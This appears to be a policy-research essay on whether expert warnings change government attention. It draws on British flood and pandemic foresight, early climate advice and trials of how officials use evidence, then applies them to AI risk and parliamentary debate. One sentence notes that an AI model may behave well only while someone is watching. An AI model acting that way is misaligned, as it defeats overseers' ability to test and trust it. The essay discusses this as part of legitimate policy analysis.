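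Defra responded quickly to the study. In a consultation that summer, Defra (2004) promised to take "full account" of the findings in its new flood strategy, which came out in March 2005. Defra's Director of Water told MPs that the study had also been "heavily influential" in the 2007 spending settlement, according to the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Fifth Report*. The government planned to raise flood spending from about £600 million in 2007–08 to £800 million in 2010–11. The study had recommended about £1 billion a year by 2015.

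The study deserves only part of the credit for the larger flood budget. At its launch, a minister said flood spending had already risen significantly over the previous three years, according to 4NI's *Flooding costs set to rise up to 20-fold*. Severe floods had struck in autumn 2000, and ministers announced the £800 million in July 2007, a week after floods in Hull and Sheffield. The study probably supplied the argument for a larger budget, and the floods made it hard for the Treasury to refuse.

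The floods of summer 2007 also exposed a gap in Foresight's costing. Foresight had examined flooding in towns, where rain overwhelms the drains, but the MPs pointed out that its £1 billion figure covered only rivers and the coast. Surface water flooded about two-thirds of the homes and businesses hit that summer. Foresight's figure for rivers and the coast had led to a budget, but surface water, which it had not costed, had to wait. Scientists updated the study in 2008 for Michael Pitt's official review of the floods, according to the Royal Geographical Society's *Reducing the human misery and financial cost of future floods*. A 2010 law then gave local councils responsibility for surface water.

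*From flood science to flood policy*, an evaluation done seven years after the study, found that awareness of the study was high among people who manage floods. This is weaker evidence of its effect than it sounds, because the evaluators had agreed their aims with GO-Science and looked for awareness rather than changes on the ground, which they thought would take decades. Later budgets also suggest that the study had limited influence on ministers. A new government cut planned flood spending in 2010, then provided an extra £270 million after the storms of winter 2013–14.

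### Pandemics

Foresight turned to infectious diseases in 2006. More than 300 experts considered threats to people, animals and plants over the next 10 to 25 years. They expected new diseases to keep crossing from animals to humans, and recommended work on four kinds of technology: data systems for spotting outbreaks, genetic analysis of new pathogens, portable tests, and rapid screening at places such as airports. All four proved relevant in 2020. The best-documented result was a disease surveillance centre for southern Africa, founded in 2008. But the study was mainly about detecting diseases, and Britain's worst shortage in March 2020 was of laboratories and staff for large-scale testing and tracing.

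A flu pandemic had been at or near the top of the National Risk Register since the first edition in 2008. The health department, which was in charge of preparing for one, bought antiviral drugs and protective equipment, wrote a national strategy in 2011 and rehearsed a severe outbreak in 2016. Few warnings of a future catastrophe have received as much staff time and money.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, reported in July 2024 on why this wasn't enough. Hallett found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had planned for flu, and had planned to cope with its spread rather than prevent it. The 2017 register allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic flu but only about 100 from any other new infectious disease. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

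The advisers share the blame. Hallett found that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not question it enough, and that the advisers were prone to groupthink. By June 2020 officials had fully implemented only eight of the 22 lessons from the 2016 exercise, partly because staff had moved to planning for a no-deal Brexit. Hallett recommended an independent body to check preparations, regular national exercises, and outsiders to challenge official advice.

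### What did the more successful warnings have in common?

The table gives the time from each warning to the first clear action on the problem, but it does not show whether the warning caused the action.

| Warning | Who received it | New staff or money | Decision to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide appendix, 1965 | Johnson | National climate office, 1978 (13 years) | Emissions law, 2022 (57 years) |
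| Press's memo, 1977 | Carter | The same office (1 year) | The same law (45 years) |
| Charney report, 1979 | OSTP | Academy study, funded in full in 1981 (2 years) | The same law (43 years) |
| *Future Flooding*, 2004 | Defra | Larger flood budget from 2008 (4 years) | Surface water law, 2010 (6 years) |
| Infectious disease study, 2006 | British ministers | Surveillance centre in Africa, 2008 (2 years) | No known decision before Covid-19 |

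The one year between Press's warning and the climate programme is misleading, because White House staff had begun drafting the programme in 1974, and the office that Congress created had a weak mandate and a budget of a few million dollars.

*Future Flooding* had a department responsible for the problem, costed options, and floods that everyone could see. The climate warnings of the 1960s and 1970s had none of these advantages. Pandemic flu had all three, since swine flu had reached Britain in 2009. But swine flu turned out to be mild, and the strategy officials wrote two years later could not cope with a severe outbreak of another disease. In South Korea, MERS, a coronavirus, killed 38 people in 2015. The country then changed its laws and expanded its testing, and in early 2020 it could trace the kind of Covid-19 cases that Britain was missing. Officials pay attention to visible events,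 but they tend to prepare for a repeat of the last one.

The protection of the ozone layer suggests that governments are also more likely to act on a warning when doing so causes little economic disruption. In the mid-1970s scientists discovered that chemicals in spray cans could damage the ozone layer. Congress restricted the chemicals in 1977, and governments agreed to limit production worldwide in 1987. According to the American Institute of Physics history, this worked partly because industry found it could profitably switch to other chemicals. Carter had no easy substitute for coal. Flood defences cost money, but they don't require a government to give up its main economic plan.

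### How far does AI resemble these cases?

There have been visible AI incidents, most notably the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Britain also comes close to having a body responsible for AI risk, since AISI now reports to the prime minister's office, but AISI tests models and cannot restrict them. Most of the options have not been costed. Toby Ord costed a few small government units in 2021, but a minister who asks what it would cost to keep control of much more capable AI will not get a figure like "£1 billion a year by 2015".

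AI is more like climate change than flooding in that the British and American governments are counting on it for growth, as Carter was counting on coal. An adviser who recommends limits is therefore arguing against the government's own programme. There is also no profitable substitute yet for the most capable models. Yoshua Bengio is trying to develop one with his work on AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals.

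AI is advancing much faster than carbon dioxide was building up. At the rate Revelle's group measured, carbon dioxide would have taken about 300 years to double, whereas the length of software task that AI can complete has been doubling in less than four months. The two quantities are very different, but their doubling times give some idea of how long a government can spend on studies. In 1980 a panel led by the economist Thomas Schelling wrote of carbon dioxide, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." It is doubtful that this is true of AI. Even the ozone treaty, a famous success, took more than a decade.

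Evidence about AI is also harder to get. Revelle's measurements came from public stations and other scientists could check them, whereas the best evidence about AI is inside companies, which can keep AISI out. But Johnson could not see carbon dioxide warming anything, and the oceans would mask much of the effect for years, while a minister can watch an AI system do a week's work in an afternoon. This makes it easier to believe that AI is powerful, but reveals little about whether people will stay in control, because a model may behave well only while someone is watching. Officials who now prepare for another Hugging Face incident could be as badly placed as those who prepared for another flu pandemic.

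### Warnings that were wrong

All three cases are famous, two of them because the danger turned out to be real. Historians ignore most warnings that came to nothing, so a sample like this makes advisers look wiser, and governments that hesitated more foolish, than they usually are.

Some scientists in the early 1970s feared a sudden ice age. Several wrote to Nixon in 1972 to recommend more research, and a government panel reported in 1974 that a freeze within a century was possible, though not likely. Most climate scientists probably already expected warming, and they were right. But the fear of cooling, together with a series of droughts, helped start the push for a national climate programme. The mistake did little harm because it led to research, which was useful whether the climate cooled or warmed.

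Swine flu was a more expensive false alarm. In July 2009 British officials told the health service to plan for up to 65,000 deaths, and 457 people died. The response cost about £1.2 billion. The 65,000 was a worst case, and the virus could have been deadlier, but many people took the figure as a prediction.

The 1965 report's warning about carbon dioxide was sound but contained an exaggeration. Revelle's group expected carbon dioxide in 2000 to be about 25 per cent above its nineteenth-century level, which was slightly too low. The report's main text, which far more people read, gave the figure as 25 per cent above the level "at present". The actual rise from 1965 to 2000 was about 15 per cent.

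Moynihan's correspondent in 1970 could not have known which group of doom-sayers was right, and advisers on AI are in much the same position. They can still consider how much would be lost by each response if the warning proved false. Little would be lost by testing models and collecting incident reports, but a great deal could be lost by stopping the development of advanced AI. A government can also err in the opposite direction, as the record on climate shows, by keeping to the more modest response for decades after the evidence has justified more.

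## Do studies show that advice changes what governments pay attention to?

Experiments show that research briefings can make officials engage with a subject, revise their estimates and occasionally adopt a policy. But the policies in those experiments were cheap and tested, and many of the officials already wanted what the policies offered. The evidence on long-term AI risk consists mostly of the timing of events and testimony. It suggests that public events, companies and campaigners have done more than advisory offices to get legislators talking about the subject.

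### Why influence is hard to measure

Much advice is private, and researchers can't observe what the British government would have paid attention to without it. They can compare countries, but countries that set up advisory offices also differ in other ways.

A less obvious problem is how offices choose their subjects. Each British Foresight project needed a lead department whose minister would chair a group of senior decision-makers and budget-holders, according to the Civil Service College's *Mainstreaming the Praxis of Foresight*. New GO-Science projects should fill evidence gaps or inform upcoming government strategies, according to Sustainable Governance Indicators' *United Kingdom*. These rules make it more likely that somebody will use the work, but they also mean a department was often interested before the scientists started.

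Suppose ministers will act on six of the ten subjects that interest them, and on one of the ten that don't, whatever their advisers write. If the office writes one report on each of the ten subjects that interest them and none on the others, a policy change will follow six of its ten reports even if nobody reads them.

Random selection avoids this problem. The political scientist Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, how he briefed about 75 legislators in a southern US state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random for each legislator, so about 19 of the 75 were briefed on any given bill. Because chance alone decided who those legislators were, if they supported the bill more than the others did, the briefing was probably the reason. The center's headline was that policymakers follow informed expertise.

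An advisory office could run a similar experiment. It could write 20 short briefings on emerging risks, send a random ten to parliamentary committees now and the rest a year later, and record which subjects came up in the meantime. This would work for mentions but badly for major decisions, which are too rare to compare this way. A responsible office also would not delay an urgent warning for the sake of an experiment.

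### What officials do with research

The best evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a national convention to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. When interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, about 32 per cent of those whose mayors had not been invited used reminders. Attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points.

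Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so the effect of an invitation was about 4 points (0.379 × 10.3). The estimated effect of attending is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 21 points.

The mayors already wanted more tax revenue, so the session only had to show them a way to get it. The session had no detectable effect on whether they used financial incentives to collect tax, which suggests that it didn't simply make them care more about tax. This fits Kingdon's finding that specialists mainly affect which options politicians consider. The study is much weaker evidence that advice can make politicians worry about something new.

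The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether American cities adopted changes they had tested. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which tests small changes to government letters and emails. The cities adopted only 27 per cent of the changes, even though their own staff had helped to design the trials and the results were local. The rate was 30 per cent when a trial found a statistically significant benefit and 25 per cent when the estimated effect was negative.

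Adoption depended on whether the city had already been sending the letter. Cities adopted 14 of 21 changes to existing letters (67 per cent) but only 6 of 52 new letters (12 per cent). Forecasters had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, not 55. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. When they asked city employees what would help adoption, the employees rated priority from decision-makers as a key factor and stronger evidence as among the least helpful. Adoption was also lower if the city's contact for the trial had left.

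Inertia is likely to affect how governments respond to advice on AI too. A recommendation to add a test to AISI's existing programme should be more likely to be adopted than one to create a new inspectorate, even if the case for the inspectorate is stronger.

Advisers on AI also need to know how officials handle uncertainty. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank events and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school programme, saw hypothetical results, and then assigned probabilities again.

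People revised their views more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to confidence intervals. They ended up too sure, with a 95 per cent range 31 per cent narrower than the rules of probability justify. Policymakers started out more certain than researchers, even though they were less familiar with the programmes.

Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias towards good news among Brazilian officials and did not find it, though such a bias would be worrying if it applied to warnings about AI. There is better evidence that officials neglect uncertainty. The Brazilian officials gave larger studies more weight, but less than the difference in size seemed to justify. A minister who hears that the chance of a catastrophe is "5 to 50 per cent" may therefore remember one number and forget the range. Vivalt and Coville found that people responded better to sample sizes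 than to equivalent confidence intervals, so an adviser might help by adding that, say, 12 of 40 experts put the chance above 20 per cent.

### What carries over to a risk with no trials?

Mayors can read trials of reminder letters, but nobody can run a trial of losing control of AI. There are also no local results on it, and officials care about local results. In Vivalt, Coville and KC's *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, policymakers chose between hypothetical programmes to raise school enrolment. They preferred evidence from another region to a local evaluation only if it had an advantage of 5.8 percentage points. They also accepted a programme with an effect 5.0 points smaller if a local expert recommended it.

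When a catastrophe has never happened anywhere, officials may have to rely mostly on an expert's recommendation. That could help a national body such as AISI more than a distant UN panel. It also makes the choice of expert more important, because officials would have few results to check the advice against.

Governments can test some of the precautions, though not the catastrophe itself. A government could require incident reports from a random half of its AI suppliers and see whether it learns of more problems from them. It could also test whether a hospital can work for a day without its AI systems. The Brazilian and American findings are a fair guide for measures like these, but a poor guide to whether a warning could persuade a government to give up a technology it is counting on for growth.

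### Do legislators open emails about AI?

In one experiment on AI policy, described in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received expert information, some received a story, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent.

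These are relative increases, so if 50 of every 1,000 control offices had responded, expert information would have raised the number to 64 and a story to 67. According to a summary in The Living Library, "engagement" meant clicking on a fact sheet or story, or signing up for or attending a webinar. That is a weak form of attention, but because the study was randomised, it is unusually good evidence that an unsolicited message can increase such attention.

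The stories were about competition with China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, so the experiment did not test warnings about loss of control. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more, which is encouraging for anyone raising an unfamiliar risk. Stories did at least as well as expert information, which matters because advisory offices mostly produce expert information, while the stories come from films, campaigners and break-ins.

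### Evaluations of foresight offices

Evaluations of foresight offices have asked broader questions than the experiments did, but with weaker methods. PREST, a research group at the University of Manchester, evaluated Britain's Foresight programme in 2006 and found that it had "directly informed national policies and programmes". The evidence included accounts from stakeholders and from the teams that had done the work. *Impact of technology foresight* (Cassingena Harper, 2013), a review of several countries' programmes, quotes that finding but concludes that the evidence of effects on innovation policy is limited. *Assessing the impact of the UK's evolving national foresight programme* (Georghiou, Keenan and Miles, 2010) draws on the same evaluation and questions how far the programme had responded to being evaluated.

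Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler (2008) carried out a more thorough review at the London School of Economics, *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme*. They interviewed 50 people about eight projects and surveyed others online. They then searched websites and the press for references to each project, which let them check people's memories. Foresight had commissioned the review, but some of the findings were unflattering.

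The flood study and a 2007 project on obesity had by far the most influence. Both finished just before the government published a major strategy on the same subject. The timing helped officials use the research, but it also means ministers were already preparing to act. *Cognitive Systems*, a project on neuroscience and computer science, was the closest of the eight to AI. Dunleavy and colleagues struggled to find any major effect it had on government, though it helped shape later research programmes.

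It helps to separate what people reported from what outsiders could observe:

| Claimed effect | Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The transport department used Foresight's scenarios in its business planning | One researcher said so, but Dunleavy and colleagues found nobody at the department to confirm it | Very little |
| The flood study helped to increase flood spending | Civil servants credited it in part, and the budget did rise | A real change, with a reported cause |
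| The obesity project led to a National Obesity Observatory | The health department was paying about £780,000 a year for it | A real change, with a fairly direct link |
| South Korea's 2008 foresight exercise shaped its research policy | The government kept 90 of the 200 technologies selected as national priorities | A real change, with a direct link |
| Departments use GO-Science's AI scenarios widely | GO-Science says so | That the office believes it |

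The South Korean link is so clear because a 2001 law requires the government to hold regular foresight exercises and put the results into its science policy. But the Korean exercise picked technologies to support, which is easier for ministers to accept than a list of technologies to restrain.

GO-Science later commissioned a wider review, the School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), which covered eight countries, including Canada, Finland, Singapore and the United States. Policymakers told the reviewers that foresight was valuable, but linking a particular piece of work to a particular policy change was much harder. The review cites Singapore's faster recovery from the global financial crisis than other countries as a sign of foresight's value, but this is weak evidence because Singapore also had large financial reserves.

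The reviewers made a more persuasive case that foresight can fail to influence governments. Many foresight exercises had identified pandemics as a major issue, but governments had not acted or had let their attention lapse.

Work published in 2026 has not filled the gap. ANZSOG's *Using strategic foresight as evidence in policymaking* (2026) summarises a May article by Laura De Vito and Gaia Taffoni, which points out that foresight has no agreed quality benchmarks and that scenarios may not lead to immediate action. The article is conceptual and does not measure influence. In July, the United Nations governance office UNPOG concluded in *Institutionalizing Foresight* (2026) that most foresight units remain isolated from governments' core decisions. If that is right, the existence of an office is poor evidence that decision-makers listen to it.

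### Counting talk of AI risk

The results of counting words in speeches depend on what the researcher chooses to count, even though the method seems more objective than asking people what influenced them. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* examines British parliamentary speeches about AI from 2015 to 2022 and describes the many choices this required about filtering, sampling and cut-offs. The speeches end about a month after ChatGPT's release, too early to show its effect.

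Even people who read a speech can find it hard to classify. In the House of Lords debate of 8 January 2026, Baroness Kidron spoke of both runaway AI and dependence on systems that the state can "neither inspect nor exit", according to Hansard. One researcher might count the speech as concern about loss of control and another as concern about corporate power.

American documents now have a worse problem because federal agencies must call AI "super intelligence". Searches for that term will show an enormous increase in mentions unrelated to concern about superintelligence.

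Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, identifies three especially prominent ways of discussing AI in US policy, as an economic, a geopolitical or an ethical issue. Existential risk is not one of the three, but senior politicians were aware of it by then. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes four senators, including Chuck Schumer, who wanted policy to reflect how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was and how great its risks would be.

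*What Washington Says About AGI* used an AI model to research every member of Congress and found roughly 20 who took AGI seriously, or under 4 per cent of the 535. Some of them, such as the Republicans Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, were worried only about losing a race to China. The count may be too low, because members can be worried without saying so in public.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted opinion articles in Swedish newspapers by whether they stressed short-term risks, long-term risks or neither. It concluded that academics, not politicians, were leading the debate. But academics write a lot of opinion articles, so this is better evidence about public argument than about what ministers were reading.

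### What came before the debates?

Dates are cruder evidence than word counts but easier to check. The table lists some occasions when legislators discussed advanced AI and what had happened shortly before each one.

| Date | What legislators did | Outside event | Official advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A Lords committee began hearings on large language models | ChatGPT's release, ten months earlier | GO-Science published its paper a month later |
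| June 2025 | Members of a US House committee asked about superintelligence and loss of control | The Chinese company DeepSeek's powerful model, that January | The first International AI Safety Report, also that January |
| 10 December 2025 | MPs debated AI safety | No single obvious trigger | AISI published its trends report eight days later |
| January 2026 | The Lords debated loss of control and superintelligence | No single obvious trigger | AISI's trends report, the month before |
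| September 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence | The Hugging Face break-in, in July | The UN panel's preliminary report, also in July |

Some legislators have explained why they took up AI. Opening the 2023 hearings, the chair of the Communications and Digital Committee said the subject was chosen partly because ChatGPT had entered "the public consciousness". Sanders argued that the companies' own leaders admit they are losing control of a dangerous technology (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). That same month, LaCasse linked growing concern in Congress to the recent cyber incidents (*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026).

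Campaigners also affect what governments pay attention to. At the June 2025 hearing, members questioned Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. A July piece in Fortune (2026), linked to the campaign group ControlAI, covered warnings about superintelligence from politicians in London.

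The independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened the British MPs' debate (Parallel Parliament (2025)) before AISI's trends report came out, so the report cannot have prompted it. In January, AISI supplied evidence for discussions that others had started, first through the House of Lords Library briefing. Then, on 26 January, the government answered a question about superintelligence by pointing to AISI's work on emerging risks (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

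AISI also influenced at least one peer's view of what to do. Later that week, Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, told the Lords that a moratorium on superintelligence would be unenforceable. He said he had reached this view after talking with colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute (Lovkush, *A pause on superintelligent AI?*). A researcher who measured AISI's influence only by how much alarm it caused would miss this documented case, in which advisers led a legislator away from the strictest option.

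### How to separate a report from a shock

Suppose members of a parliament mentioned the risk of losing control of AI 10 times last year and 100 times this year. An advisory office published a report on 1 March, and on 1 July an AI system caused a widely publicised accident. The office claims credit for the rise. The yearly totals can't settle the matter, but monthly figures help:

| Period | Mentions per month | Total |
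|---|---|---|
| January and February | 1 | 2 |
| March to June, after the report | 2 | 8 |
| July to December, after the accident | 15 | 90 |

The report seems to have added one mention a month. If that increase lasted for the remaining ten months of the year, the report accounts for 10 mentions. The usual rate accounts for another 12, which leaves 78 for the accident.

Suppose a similar country had news of the same accident but no report, and its mentions rose from 10 to 60. The accident alone would then seem to account for about 50 extra mentions. The first country had 90 extra, so the report might have caused 40 of them, not 10.

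Both estimates could be right. The report might have added 10 mentions by itself and another 30 because the accident sent people looking for something to quote. Kingdon's policy windows would produce this pattern. But the comparison works only if mentions would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries and nobody in the second country read the report.

The researcher should also count all mentions of AI. If these rose from 200 to 2,000, loss of control stayed at 5 per cent of the discussion, and members were simply talking more about AI. Reading the speeches would show how many cited the report or used its figures, though members may cite a report to support a view they already held. It would be best if the office sent its report to a random half of the members at first. If those members then raised the subject 60 times and the others 40 times, the difference would be hard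 to explain without the report, unless a few enthusiasts had made most of the speeches.

July 2026 is an especially hard case because the UN panel's preliminary report and the break-in at Hugging Face both came that month, so monthly counts could not separate their effects. Comparing countries would not help much either, because both the report and news of the break-in were available everywhere. Researchers would have to rely on citations and private records, unless an office randomises who gets its next warning.
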